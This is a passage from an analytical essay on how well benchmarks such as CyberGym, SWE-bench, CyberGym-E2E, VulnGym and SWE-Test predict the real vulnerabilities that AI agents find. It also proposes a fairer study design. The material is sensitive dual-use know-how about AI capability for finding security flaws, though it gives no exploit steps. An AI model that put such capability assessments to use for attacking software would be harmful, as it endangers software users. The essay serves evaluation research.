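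How a model got its SWE-bench score therefore affects what the score predicts. Suppose a general model and a model tuned for SWE-bench both resolve 40% of its issues. The general model probably reached that score through improvements that also help it read C code and build test files, while the tuned one may have improved at little else. SWE-bench could predict discoveries well among general models but poorly if the comparison includes tuned ones.

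### Security agents and coding agents with the same model

Wang and colleagues also kept the model fixed, using GPT-4.1, and compared four scaffolds. Two were general coding agents and two were agents for capture-the-flag contests. Each agent had a budget of about $2 per task.

| Agent | Built for | Vulnerabilities reproduced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenHands | General coding | 9.4% |
| Cybench agent | Capture-the-flag contests | 9.0% |
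| Codex CLI | General coding | 7.4% |
| EnIGMA | Capture-the-flag contests | 7.2% |

The security agents had no advantage. All four agents mostly ran commands to search and read files, as a coding agent does on any unfamiliar project. This comparison is better evidence than the tuned models on whether reproduction needs special security tools, because every row used the same model. But it covers only security scaffolds designed for short puzzles, and one designed for large C codebases might do better.

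The four agents solved different sets of tasks. Combined, they solved 18.4%, nearly double the best single score, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the agents have complementary abilities. But there was a good deal of overlap, since the combined score would have been about 29% if the agents' successes had been independent. Some of the gain may also be luck, because running OpenHands four times would have solved more tasks than running it once, as repeated passes did in HoF-Bench. Without comparing the four agents to four runs of OpenHands, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from different abilities and how much from extra attempts.

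Changing the scaffold moved the score by about two points, while the best and worst models were almost 18 points apart. Other scaffolds and settings can have a much larger effect. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) ran two scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, and GPT-5.5's score ranged from 60.8% to 82.2% depending on the scaffold and the amount of reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6's ranged only from 75.6% to 79.8%. Opus 4.6 was well ahead with reasoning off, but GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting was ahead in the same scaffold. Using SWE-bench to predict which of these models will find more bugs therefore requires first deciding which setting the search will use.

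### Adding models from 2026

The scores in the CyberGym paper are well out of date. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) gives the best score in its survey as 83.6%, for GPT-5.6 Sol. *Section 3*, an online summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, gives 51% for Opus 4.5, 65% for Sonnet 4.6, 67% for Opus 4.6 and 83% for Mythos Preview.

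Very few of these scores can be compared with the discoveries that companies have announced. Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox and Mythos Preview later found 271, but Mozilla had built a much better search pipeline in between and may have used far more runs. Developers also test their own models in their own scaffolds, so scores from different companies are only approximately comparable, as *Feyospace-v1* warns.

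Anthropic's regular test on OSS-Fuzz projects, which it ran on both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, is the closest match to the CyberGym experiment. The test counts crashes, not vulnerabilities confirmed by maintainers, and comparing the two models assumes they had the same scaffold.

The ratio of CyberGym scores is a poor predictor of how many more crashes Mythos Preview produced than Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview's score is only about 1.25 times as high, but it produced more than twice as many crashes. Scores can't go above 100%, so the ratio between two high scores is always small. The odds of success, *p* / (1 − *p*) where *p* is the success rate, don't have this limit. A score of 50% means odds of 1, and a score of 80% means odds of 4.

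Odds should also predict discoveries better than success rates do. Suppose one model has twice another's odds of finding each bug. If the weaker model finds a bug half the time, the stronger one finds it 67% of the time. If the weaker model finds a bug 1% of the time, the stronger one finds it about 2% of the time, or twice as often. Unknown bugs in well-tested software are mostly hard to find, so twice the odds on a benchmark should mean roughly twice as many discoveries.

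| Pair of models | CyberGym scores | Ratio of odds | Found in real software | Ratio found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, high reasoning | 9.4% and 22.0% | 2.7 | 7 and 22 zero-days | 3.1 |
| Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview | 66.6% and 83.1% | 2.5 | 250–275 and 595 low-severity crashes | 2.2 to 2.4 |

The agreement is surprisingly good, but it could easily be a coincidence. The counts in the top row are small, and if GPT-4.1 had found 10 bugs instead of 7, the ratio would have been 2.2. The bottom row depends on the score used for Opus 4.6. The research organisation Epoch AI uses 74% in its analysis of Mythos Preview, following a note in Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.7, which lowers the ratio of odds to 1.7.

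Coding scores predict the second pair about as well. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a post on Hugging Face's forum, reports that Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview scored 80.8% and 93.9%, respectively, on SWE-bench Verified, and 53.4% and 77.8% on the harder SWE-bench Pro. The odds ratios are 3.7 and 3.1. Both are somewhat too high but in the right direction, even though neither benchmark was designed to measure security skill. The SWE-bench-tuned models had made coding scores look useless for this purpose. They probably work better here because Mythos Preview improved at nearly everything, not just at resolving Python issues.

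XBOW, an automated security testing company, also reports its results as odds. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, Mythos Preview's odds of detecting a vulnerability in XBOW's tests were about 11, compared with about 7.5 for GPT-5.5. These odds correspond to success rates of 92% and 88%, which look almost the same. If the reasoning about odds is right, Mythos Preview should find nearly 50% more bugs than GPT-5.5 in an equal search. XBOW's figures come from an internal benchmark, so they can't confirm this.

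Future models will be harder to add to the table. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, has sections on four cyber capability tests. It has no section on CyberGym but still includes the OSS-Fuzz test, so for Anthropic's newest models we may have the count of crashes in real projects without the CyberGym score that was meant to predict it.

### Scores and discoveries both rise with release date

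In both pairs in the table, the better model is also the newer one. The GPT-4.1 version that Wang and colleagues used dates from April 2025 and the GPT-5 version from August. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Mythos Preview in April. Ranking each pair by release date would have given the correct order without CyberGym scores.

Testing more models wouldn't necessarily solve this. Newer models tend to score higher on almost every benchmark and to find more bugs. Two quantities that both rise over time will be correlated even if one doesn't affect the other, as the price of bread and the number of websites were in the 1990s. Here is an invented example with six models.

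| Model | Released | Benchmark score | Bugs found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2024 | 10% | 4 |
| B | 2024 | 14% | 2 |
| C | 2025 | 30% | 12 |
| D | 2025 | 34% | 10 |
| E | 2026 | 50% | 20 |
| F | 2026 | 54% | 18 |

Across all the models, benchmark score correlates with the number of bugs found at 0.96, but release year alone is a better predictor, at 0.99. Among models released in the same year, the one with the higher score always finds fewer bugs, so a company that used the benchmark to choose between E and F would pick the one that finds fewer.

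One way to remove the trend is to subtract each year's average from the scores and the bug counts. Model A then scores two points below average and finds one more bug than average, and Model B does the reverse. The same happens in 2025 and 2026, and the correlation falls from 0.96 to −1. A benchmark adds information only if some of the correlation remains after this step.

Real benchmark data has the same problem. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how 17 benchmarks rank models and finds a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and only slightly lower, at 0.68, for benchmarks in different categories. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* notes that correlations are higher for benchmarks that cover a wide range of dates, because models released years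 apart differ on almost any task.

If this pattern holds for vulnerability discovery, a mathematics benchmark would probably correlate with yield too, so a high correlation for CyberGym or SWE-bench would be unremarkable. To show that CyberGym measures something about security, researchers would need evidence that it predicts yield better than a general capability index does among models of about the same age.

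Models that depart from the trend are the most useful for testing whether benchmark scores predict discoveries. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and estimates that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. If Mythos Preview also found as many bugs as the trend in discoveries predicts for a model released seven months later, release date couldn't explain the agreement between its score and its discoveries.

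Discoveries jumped when Mythos Preview came out. Epoch AI found that the number of High and Critical vulnerabilities at 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But spending jumped at the same time, since Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits to Project Glasswing. Epoch AI therefore considers it unclear how much better the model was at finding vulnerabilities on a fixed budget. The index is also a doubtful match for these counts, because most of its benchmarks test whether a model can exploit a known vulnerability.

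Some of the published benchmark results for Mythos Preview come from an early version that was close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, while Glasswing's members used a much stronger version from April. Pairing the early version's scores with the April version's discoveries would make the benchmarks look worse at predicting yield than they are.

The GPT-5 run that Wang and colleagues left out would avoid confounding by model age and training data. GPT-5 scored 7.7% with minimal reasoning and 22.0% with high reasoning, with the same release date and training in both cases. If it found four zero-days in the 431 projects with minimal reasoning and 22 with high reasoning, the benchmark score would have predicted a difference that could not be explained by either.

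### Larger comparisons on equal budgets

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) comes much closer to providing the field data needed to test prediction. Seven models each ran 12 searches of compiled Windows components, with the same output budget for each search. Sol found 116 distinct bugs, Opus 56, Grok 25 and Luna four. Three open-weight models found between 13 and 19 each.

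The best model found 29 times as many bugs as the worst, a difference that a good benchmark should easily predict. CyberGym isn't the natural choice, since it gives the agent source code and these targets had none. HoF-Bench scores may not predict these discoveries well either. GPT-5.6 luna ranked first among the benchmark's ten inexpensive models at rediscovering known CVEs in source code, ahead of several open-weight models. If the Luna in the Windows study is the same model, being good at recognising a bug in the right file didn't make it good at an open-ended search of compiled code.

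The amount of searching doesn't explain the differences in the Windows study. Across the 84 searches, the number of distinct functions a model inspected had almost no correlation with the number of bugs it found (−0.04). Running the software more often was only weakly correlated with finding more bugs (+0.29).

The models also often inspected a faulty function but failed to notice or demonstrate the flaw. According to the logs, each model had inspected between 40% and 71% of the functions containing bugs it never reported. It was three to seven times as likely to inspect one of these functions as an average function. If most searches fail after reaching the right function, a benchmark with a localization hint could still predict yield fairly well.

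*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) covers more models and uses source code. It runs 24 combinations of model and supporting software in one fixed scaffold and records each one's externally confirmed security findings, false reports and cost. The reviewed collection contains 841 confirmed findings, including 65 that did not come from any run in the main comparison. These counts are better evidence than crashes because outsiders confirmed the findings, and 24 combinations are enough to check whether, among models of similar age, the one with the higher benchmark score usually finds more.

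The same data could also show which kind of benchmark best predicts discoveries. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem et al., 2026) extends CyberGym to the whole process of discovering, triggering and patching a vulnerability, using 920 real vulnerabilities from 139 projects. If scores on the discovery part predicted the 24 yields much better than ordinary CyberGym scores did, a likely reason would be the description that CyberGym gives its agents. If SWE-bench scores predicted the yields as well as either of these scores, a separate security benchmark would add little to a forecast of how many bugs a model will find.

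## What repository benchmarks leave out

CyberGym ranked GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 correctly but poorly predicted how many vulnerabilities either would find in current software. One likely cause is that its main task includes a description of what to look for. Other likely causes are the kinds of bug it covers, the lack of a penalty for false reports, and faults in some tasks.

### How much the hints help

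Wang and colleagues measured the effect of hints by running GPT-4.1 on CyberGym with four amounts of information.

| What the agent received | Target vulnerability reproduced |
| --- | --- |
| The unpatched code | 3.5% |
| The code and a description | 9.4% |
| The same, plus a stack trace from the crash | 13.1% |
| The same, plus the patch and patched code | 17.1% |

The description almost triples the chance of success, and searches for bugs in the field usually have nothing like it. But GPT-4.1 still failed on 83% of the tasks when it had all the information provided, including the lines that developers changed to fix the bug. For this model, finding the bug was only part of the difficulty, and most of the rest was building an input that triggered it.

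Hints don't distort a comparison between models if they help all of them about equally. Wang and colleagues tried the four levels on only one model, so their results can't show whether hints do this. Shi and colleagues tested several models in two settings of CyberGym-E2E. In the patch-only setting, the agent gets an input that crashes the program, along with the crash log, and must fix the bug. In the end-to-end setting, it gets only the code and a working build. It must find a vulnerability, trigger it and write a patch that stops the crash without failing the developers' tests. Each task had a limit of 90 minutes and, except in the last row of the table below, $10.

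| Model | Patched a known bug | Found and patched any vulnerability | Found and patched the intended one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 65.9% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 43.8% | 20.5% |
| Opus 4.6 | 84.1% | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| Opus 4.6, no spending limit | 85.8% | 62.6% | 26.2% |

With the $10 limit, the three models are within about four points of each other at patching, but 28 points apart when they have to find the bug themselves. SWE-bench is much closer to the patch-only setting, since its agents also start with evidence of a known problem and have to edit the code. GPT-5.4 triggered a crash in 67.9% of tasks and produced a working patch in almost all of those, so most of its failures came at the discovery stage.

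Price explains part of the gap. Opus 4.6 with no spending limit came close to GPT-5.4 with one. The older Opus 4.5 succeeded on 0.4% of tasks at $1 each, 19.2% at $10 and 34.1% with no limit. GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded on 4.4% at $1, eleven times the rate of Opus 4.5, but its 20.7% at $10 was about the same. A score measured at one budget can therefore be a poor predictor of how a model will do in a search with a different budget.

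About two-thirds of GPT-5.4's successes fixed a vulnerability other than the intended one. Shi and colleagues count these as successes, which is closer to field practice than CyberGym's rule. But the agents searched old versions of the software, which can contain many bugs that developers have since fixed, so a 66% success rate doesn't mean GPT-5.4 would find a vulnerability in two-thirds of today's projects.

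Shi and colleagues write that successful agents typically begin by reading the vulnerability description, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that the end-to-end setting withholds it. If some agents did have a description in that setting, the end-to-end scores overstate what they can do without one.

The way the researchers built the benchmark also favours AI agents. They used an agent to find, build and run each project's tests, and dropped projects where it couldn't do so. This was the main reason the number of candidate vulnerabilities fell from about 1,200 to about 800. A company that wants to search a particular project can't drop it just because it is awkward to build, and in DARPA's final, some teams lost most of their points because of problems of this kind.

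### Bugs that never crash a program

Like CyberGym, CyberGym-E2E covers only memory errors in C and C++ programs. Wang and colleagues defend this restriction by citing reports from Google, Microsoft and Mozilla in which such errors make up more than 70% of high-severity vulnerabilities. All three maintain very large C and C++ codebases.

Other software has different kinds of vulnerabilities. *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (Priyanshu, Vijay et al., 2026) collected 500 vulnerabilities from public GitHub security advisories, mostly for packages written in Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust. The most common weakness was resource exhaustion, where an attacker makes a program use up its memory or processing time. Poor input validation came next, followed by information leaks and access to files outside a permitted folder. AISLE's discoveries are similarly varied, as 50 of the 95 in HoF-Bench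 were in JavaScript or PHP.

CyberGym doesn't test whether a model can recognise a flaw that depends on who should have access to data. Suppose a web application lets any customer download another customer's invoices. The program runs normally and no sanitizer reports an error. To recognise the flaw, a model has to work out who should be able to see an invoice, and the code may not state that rule anywhere.

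Working out an application's rules for who may do what is arguably closer to general coding than CyberGym's tasks are, since developers also need to know these rules to build the application. HoF-Bench offers a little support for this, since most of its inexpensive models found the typical login or permission flaw in JavaScript. A model with a low CyberGym score could therefore still be useful for checking web applications, and the score would not reflect that.

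CyberGym's bugs were also all found by fuzzers. They can still be hard to find, since fuzzers take a median of 324 days to reveal a vulnerability in OSS-Fuzz projects, according to research that Wang and colleagues cite. But an existing harness could reach each bug, and a sanitizer could detect it. The benchmark therefore excludes bugs that fuzzers miss, such as Big Sleep's SQLite bug and the flaw in OpenSSL's signing tool, even though AI adds most to existing security testing by finding bugs of this kind.

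Even among memory errors, the mix of tasks affects how far apart two models appear. On CyberGym, Claude Sonnet 4 was about 1.3 times as successful as GPT-4.1 when the input that originally triggered the bug was under ten bytes. For inputs of 100 bytes or more, it was between 1.5 and 4.6 times as successful, depending on the length. A benchmark made up mostly of short inputs would therefore understate the gap between the two models in a search of programs that read complicated files.

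### Finding the right code

An agent that searches a large project first has to decide which code to look at. HoF-Bench removes this step by naming the files. Priyanshu and colleagues built their benchmark to measure how well agents do this step. The agent gets a repository and a general description of one class of weakness, such as improper handling of input on web pages. It can issue up to 15 commands to list, search and read files, but can't run the program. It then predicts which files contain the vulnerability.

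The score is F1, which combines precision *P*, the share of named files that are correct, with recall *R*, the share of correct files that the agent named:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

If the fix changed three files and the agent names two files, one of them correct, precision is 1/2, recall is 1/3 and F1 is 0.4. The best of the 27 models, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, averaged an F1 of 0.229. In 38.4% of the tasks, no model named a correct file.

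These low scores probably exaggerate the difficulty. Files count as correct if developers changed them in the fix, so an agent can understand the flaw and still lose points for naming the file where the damage happens. Fifteen commands is also very few for a large project. The average score across all models was 0.598 for repositories under 100 KB and 0.058 for those over 10 MB.

Differences between the models are more informative. Antares-3B, a small model trained to locate vulnerabilities, scored 0.223, almost the same as GPT-5.5. CodeScout-14B, which is several times larger and trained to find the code relevant to ordinary software issues, scored 0.044. But CodeScout ended 59% of its attempts without naming any file, compared with fewer than 3% for Antares-3B, so some of what Antares learned may simply be to give an answer within the limit. That possibility weakens the scores as evidence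 that locating vulnerabilities takes a skill that ordinary code search doesn't teach.

A model's caution about security work can also lower its score. GPT-5 scored 0.048, half of what the smaller GPT-5 Mini scored. Priyanshu and colleagues point out that, according to OpenAI's documentation, GPT-5 refuses some security tasks, so its score may be a poor measure of how well it can find vulnerable code.

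*VulnGym* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) requires a more exact answer. The benchmark contains 184 GitHub advisories for 23 popular projects. The agent must identify where an outsider's input enters the program, the operation where the harm occurs, and the path between them. Because the agent receives the advisory's title and description, the benchmark doesn't test unaided discovery.

The agents did badly even with that help. On the hard cases, whose paths have at least nine steps, the best combination of model and scaffold identified 7 of 31 vulnerabilities. Ji and colleagues then gave the agents one end of the path and asked for the other. At best, the agents found 30% of the harmful operations when told where the input entered, and 19% of the entry points when told the harmful operation.

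These agents thus seem to find it easier to recognise a dangerous operation than to work out how an outsider could reach it. Whether a bug is a vulnerability depends largely on reachability, which seldom matters for an ordinary SWE-bench issue. However, VulnGym's grading is strict, because both ends of the path must be within five lines of the reference answer. The experiments also didn't include models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and stronger models might do much better.

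### Reading the code and leaving it out of the report

An agent can also open the right code and fail to use it. In *VulContextBench*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models a codebase and a change that had introduced a vulnerability. The models had to explore the code, judge whether the change was dangerous and cite the code that supported their conclusion. The 111 changes come from 83 repositories in five languages. For each change, an annotator marked the functions and other blocks of code needed to understand the flaw.

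| Model | Relevant code it opened | Relevant code it cited | Correct verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 73% | 36% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81% | 34% | 62% |
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 36% | 56% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 91% | 32% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81% | 14% | 75% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 86% | 13% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76% | 9% | 17% |

Every model opened most of the relevant code and cited half of it or less. Kimi K3 opened the most code and GPT-5.5 the least, but opening more didn't lead to better verdicts. Similarly, models in the study of Windows components often inspected a faulty function without reporting the flaw.

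A missing citation doesn't always mean the model failed to understand the code. Gemini 3.1 Pro cited only 14% of the relevant code, perhaps just because it writes short reports, but 70% of what it cited was relevant and its verdicts were the second best.

A separate check gives better evidence that selecting the right code matters. GPT-5.5 identified the vulnerability in 27% of attempts when it saw only the change, and in 75% when it also saw the code the annotator had selected. A benchmark that supplies selected code therefore removes a large part of the work. However, agents running GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had proposed the selections that the annotator reviewed, which may also have helped those two models in the main test.

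Another weakness of the verdicts is that all 111 changes introduced a vulnerability, so a model that called every change dangerous would get a perfect score.

### Reaching the code without triggering the bug

GPT-4.1's results when given the patch suggest that building an input that triggers the bug can be harder than finding the bug. *SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) separates the two steps. It gives the agent the source code of a C or C++ program and picks a branch, a point where the program takes one of two paths depending on a condition. The agent has to write an input that sends the program down the chosen path. A fuzzer had already reached each of the 60 targets, so a solution is known to exist. In one version of the task, the agent can also ask how close its input came.

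Seven models attempted the tasks with and without feedback in the Claude Code scaffold. Without feedback, their inputs reached the function containing the branch in 62.6% of attempts but took the branch in only 19.3%. With feedback, those rates rose to 75.2% and 36.4%. About half of the inputs that reached the function with feedback still didn't meet the final condition for taking the branch. The best model, Qwen3.8-Max, succeeded on 50% of the tasks without feedback and 55% with it.

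Developers routinely work out what a condition requires when they write tests for rare cases. SWE-bench seldom involves doing this for a branch deep in a program. CyberGym does, but a failed task doesn't show whether the agent looked in the wrong place or found the code and couldn't satisfy its conditions.

The scaffold mattered much more here than for GPT-4.1 on CyberGym. Qwen3.7-Max succeeded on 30% of the feedback tasks in Claude Code, 13.3% in its developer's scaffold and none in Terminus 2.

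*SWE-Test* also provides a small check on prediction. Five models spent 12 hours on each of 11 programs, looking for bugs and trying to run code that a fuzzer had not reached in 72 hours. They started from the fuzzer's inputs, so the easy parts of each program were already covered. The researchers confirmed 13 distinct bugs, some of which more than one model found.

| Model | Branch tasks without feedback | Branch tasks with feedback | Confirmed bugs found |
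| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.8-Max (preview version for the bug search) | 50.0% | 55.0% | 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 26.7% | 41.7% | 5 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 8.3% | 35.0% | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.3% | 35.0% | 2 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 15.0% | 30.0% | 0 |

The scores with feedback rank the models in the same order as the bug counts, apart from one tie. If the scores and counts were unrelated, the orders would match this well only about one time in 60. The scores without feedback match the bug counts slightly less well, because they rank Qwen3.7-Max third and it found no bugs. This difference makes sense if finding bugs depends on correcting failed attempts.

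The result is encouraging, but the counts are very small, and the bugs include hangs and incorrect behaviour as well as vulnerabilities. Each model attempted each of the 60 tasks only once, so a score of 35% has a margin of error of about 12 points. Release dates could also explain some of the agreement, since the top model is a newer version of the bottom one.

### False alarms

CyberGym lets an agent keep submitting inputs until one works, and failed attempts don't lower its score. But maintainers have to read every wrong report, as curl's maintainers did. A benchmark that ignores false alarms can rank a model highly even if the model's reports would be too much trouble to use.

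Priyanshu and colleagues also gave each model the repaired version of every repository, where the right response is to name no files. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, the best model at finding vulnerable files, still named files in 72% of the repaired repositories. Antares-3B named files in 97%, and GPT-5 Nano in only 13%, but GPT-5 Nano's F1 score for finding vulnerable files was just 0.024.

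Some alarms on repaired code may be real, because a repaired repository can still contain other vulnerabilities of the same class. A model that runs out of commands without naming a file also gets credit on repaired code. Granite-4.0-1B had a perfect score on repaired code but found no vulnerable files. The scores on repaired and vulnerable code therefore have to be read together, and no model did well on both.

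In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared eleven complete detection tools: five specialised tools built around language models, two general coding agents and four traditional analysers, which check code against fixed rules without running it. The tests used 265 known vulnerabilities and 24 current projects or parts of projects.

The general agents found far more of the 110 known vulnerabilities in C and C++ than the specialised tools did. Codex with GPT-5.4 found 66 and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 found 65. Of the two specialised tools that handle these languages, RepoAudit found two with GPT-5.4 and KNighter found none. CodeQL, a traditional analyser, found 15. Because RepoAudit and Codex used the same model, the gap between them suggests that RepoAudit's added security components hindered detection more than they helped.

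The main reason was that the specialised tools lacked information about the projects' own functions. To find a memory leak, a tool needs a list of the functions that reserve and release memory, and many projects define their own. When the researchers supplied this list, the results on 50 memory leaks changed a great deal.

| Tool | Leaks found without the list | Leaks found with the list |
| --- | --- | --- |
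| Claude Code | 40 | 48 |
| Codex | 34 | 45 |
| CodeQL | 3 | 28 |
| RepoAudit with GPT-5.4 | 0 | 24 |

The general agents had derived much of the list themselves by reading the code. In this test, that general coding skill helped more than built-in knowledge of vulnerabilities. However, the bugs were already known, and the agents had information about which kinds to look for.

Results on the current projects were much less favourable. Li and colleagues sampled 6,442 warnings from all the tools and classified 5,896 of them, about 92%, as false positives. The sample includes warnings from traditional analysers and gives more weight to tools that produce many warnings, so this figure isn't the error rate of language models. False positive rates varied widely between tools, and the lowest overall rates were 9% for C and C++ and 32% for Java.

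In 3,734 of the false positives, the tool misjudged what a piece of code does, for example by treating a harmless operation as dangerous. In another 861, it didn't follow the code across enough functions to rule out the reported vulnerability. Codex, one of the tools under test, did most of the labelling, with people checking samples, so its own false-positive rate in particular may be understated.

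### Scores near the ceiling

A benchmark also stops being informative when the best models solve nearly all of it. *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, by the security company depthfirst, argues that the industry should stop using as its main measure the CyberGym task that gives models a description of the vulnerability. Scores have risen steeply since the benchmark came out in June 2025, and depthfirst reports that several unnamed companies now claim more than 90%.

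The company depthfirst also argues that some of the remaining failures aren't the agent's fault. When it looked into failed tasks, it found descriptions that didn't match the patch and problems with the test environment, but it doesn't say how many. It isn't a neutral judge, because it has built its own replacement for the benchmark for internal use, but Wang and colleagues also found some faults. People who reviewed 300 of the tasks that had passed an automatic quality filter agreed with the filter on 96%. Wang and colleagues also found 18 tasks in which the developers' patch hadn't fully fixed the bug, and they replaced those patches with later, complete ones. Before that, an agent could have triggered the right bug in one of these tasks and still failed because the "patched" program crashed too.

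A few faulty tasks matter much more when scores are near the top than when they are low. Suppose that 4% of a benchmark's tasks are impossible, and that model A solves 95% of the rest while model B solves 98%. B's odds of success on the solvable tasks are about 2.6 times A's, so it should find roughly 2.6 times as many hard bugs in real software. But their published scores would be 91.2% and 94.1%, and the odds calculated from those scores would suggest that B finds only 1.5 times as many.

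On a subset of 300 tasks, each of those scores has a margin of error of about three points, which is as large as the gap between them, so chance can hide the difference completely. SWE-bench Verified has the same problem, since Mythos Preview's score there is also above 90%.

CyberGym's main task can still distinguish between weaker or cheaper models, whose scores are far from the ceiling. The end-to-end tasks leave the strongest models more room to improve, at least for now.

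Newer benchmarks can also contain errors. *VulContextBench* kept only 111 of 307 candidate changes after a manual check of each. Automatic tools or earlier researchers had labelled most of the candidates as having introduced a vulnerability, but often the labelled change was only the last to edit code that was already vulnerable. A benchmark that relied on such labels would penalise models for correctly judging that these changes did not introduce the vulnerability.

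### Old bugs and training data

CyberGym's vulnerabilities are public, so a model's training data may include information about them. Wang and colleagues' full comparison covers four models and splits each model's results at the date its training data ended.

| Model | Disclosed before | Disclosed after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 169 of 1,419 (11.9%) | 11 of 88 (12.5%) |
| GPT-4.1 | 133 of 1,365 (9.7%) | 8 of 142 (5.6%) |
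| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 108 of 1,394 (7.7%) | 9 of 113 (8.0%) |
| o4-mini | 33 of 1,365 (2.4%) | 4 of 142 (2.8%) |

None of the differences is statistically significant, but the test could easily miss a moderate effect. With only eight successes after the cutoff, GPT-4.1's true rate on later bugs could be anywhere from about 3% to 11%. A rate of 3% would mean that memory accounted for most of its score, while 11% would mean that memory accounted for none of it.

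The comparison is also of little use for newer models. CyberGym's latest vulnerability dates from April 2025, so there are no later tasks for comparison if a model's training data extends past that month. Scores above 80% come from models released in 2026, and the results for older models can't rule out that memory contributed to those high scores.

CyberGym-E2E added more recent vulnerabilities and repeated the comparison on two later models. With no spending limit, Opus 4.5 succeeded on 34.2% of the earlier tasks and 34.8% of the later ones, while GPT-5.2 fell from 21.7% to 13.0%. That drop could be due to chance. If it's real, memorization may have considerably inflated GPT-5.2's score on the earlier tasks, or the later bugs may be harder, since fuzzers tend to find the easy ones first.

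Comparing dates can't detect a model's general familiarity with a project, because that familiarity helps it with old and new bugs alike. This matters more for predicting how the model will do on a company's private code than on the same well-known projects, where its familiarity will still help.

Several newer benchmarks use recent vulnerabilities to limit the problem. VulnGym includes only advisories published between November 2025 and April 2026, and 34 of the 111 cases in VulContextBench have CVE IDs from 2026. Both will become more exposed to the same problem as developers train models on later data. SWE-Test should stay useful longer because its answers are inputs that the researchers keep hidden, though a model can still be familiar with the programs.

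## How to design a stronger check

In the CyberGym experiment, only two models searched current software, too few to show how closely benchmark scores and discoveries are related. A research group with access to about 30 models could run a much better test. Most of the methods already exist, because fuzzing researchers have spent years working out how to compare bug-finding tools fairly.

### A procedure

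1. Choose the models and one scaffold. Include weak models and models from many developers, and fix each one's version and reasoning setting.
2. Run every model on a coding benchmark and a security benchmark in that scaffold. Publish the scores and the planned analysis before any search begins, so that nobody can later pick whichever benchmark happens to fit.
3. Write down which projects qualify, such as all OSS-Fuzz projects whose maintainers answered a security report in the past six months. Draw 40 of them at random.
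4. Freeze one version of each project. Give every model the same budget and the same number of independent runs on it, without internet access.
5. Put all the findings into one pool, remove anything that identifies the model, and merge duplicates. Reviewers then decide which findings are real.
6. Report each real bug to its maintainers once, with a suggested fix, and credit every model that found it.
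7. On a date fixed at the start, count the vulnerabilities that maintainers have confirmed. Publish the results for every model and project, including the runs that found nothing.

Hiding the model's identity takes some care because models write in recognisable styles. Reviewers should see only the triggering input, the program's output and a few facts in a standard form. Otherwise, a reviewer who expects a famous model to be right may spend longer trying to confirm its findings.

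People should also do the same amount of work for every model. *SoK: Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) defines a useful scale for recording this. At level A3, a person still prepares each target or steps in when the agent gets stuck. At A4, the agent completes the task on a given target without help, and at A5 it also chooses its targets. Checking the results afterwards doesn't lower the level. The study should keep every model at A4.

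### Lessons from comparing fuzzers

In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018), Klees, Ruef and colleagues examined 32 papers on fuzzing and found problems with every evaluation. They also compared the fuzzer AFL with a modified version, AFLFast. On one program, a single AFL run found just over 1,200 crashing inputs and a single AFLFast run found about 800. Over 30 runs each, the medians were about 400 for AFL and 1,250 for AFLFast, so someone comparing only those two single runs would have picked the wrong fuzzer.

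*SoK: Prudent Evaluation Practices for Fuzzing* (Schloegel, Bars and colleagues, 2024) found that many researchers hadn't taken this advice. Of 150 later papers, 63% used no statistical test and 55% had an experiment with fewer than ten runs. The test that fuzzing researchers use most compares only the ranks of the results, so three runs per tool are too few. Even if every run of one tool beats every run of the other, two equally good tools would produce a result that one-sided one time in ten. Schloegel and colleagues recommend doing at least ten runs or calculating beforehand how many the study needs.

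The length of a run can also change which tool comes out ahead. In another of Klees and colleagues' tests, AFLFast led after six hours, with a median of four crashes to AFL's none, but after 24 hours AFL led by 14 to 8. A study of AI agents should therefore record when an agent found each bug and how much it had spent by then, so that readers can compare the models at several budgets.

Equal budgets need to cover everything a system does. Schloegel and colleagues found four papers in which the new fuzzer had extra preparation time that didn't count towards its limit. An AI study could make the same mistake if its budget leaves out a briefing that a model writes before the search. Tuning is harder to equalise. If engineers adjust the scaffold's prompts while watching one model, the scaffold will probably suit that model best. They should tune it with several models, on projects that aren't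 in the study.

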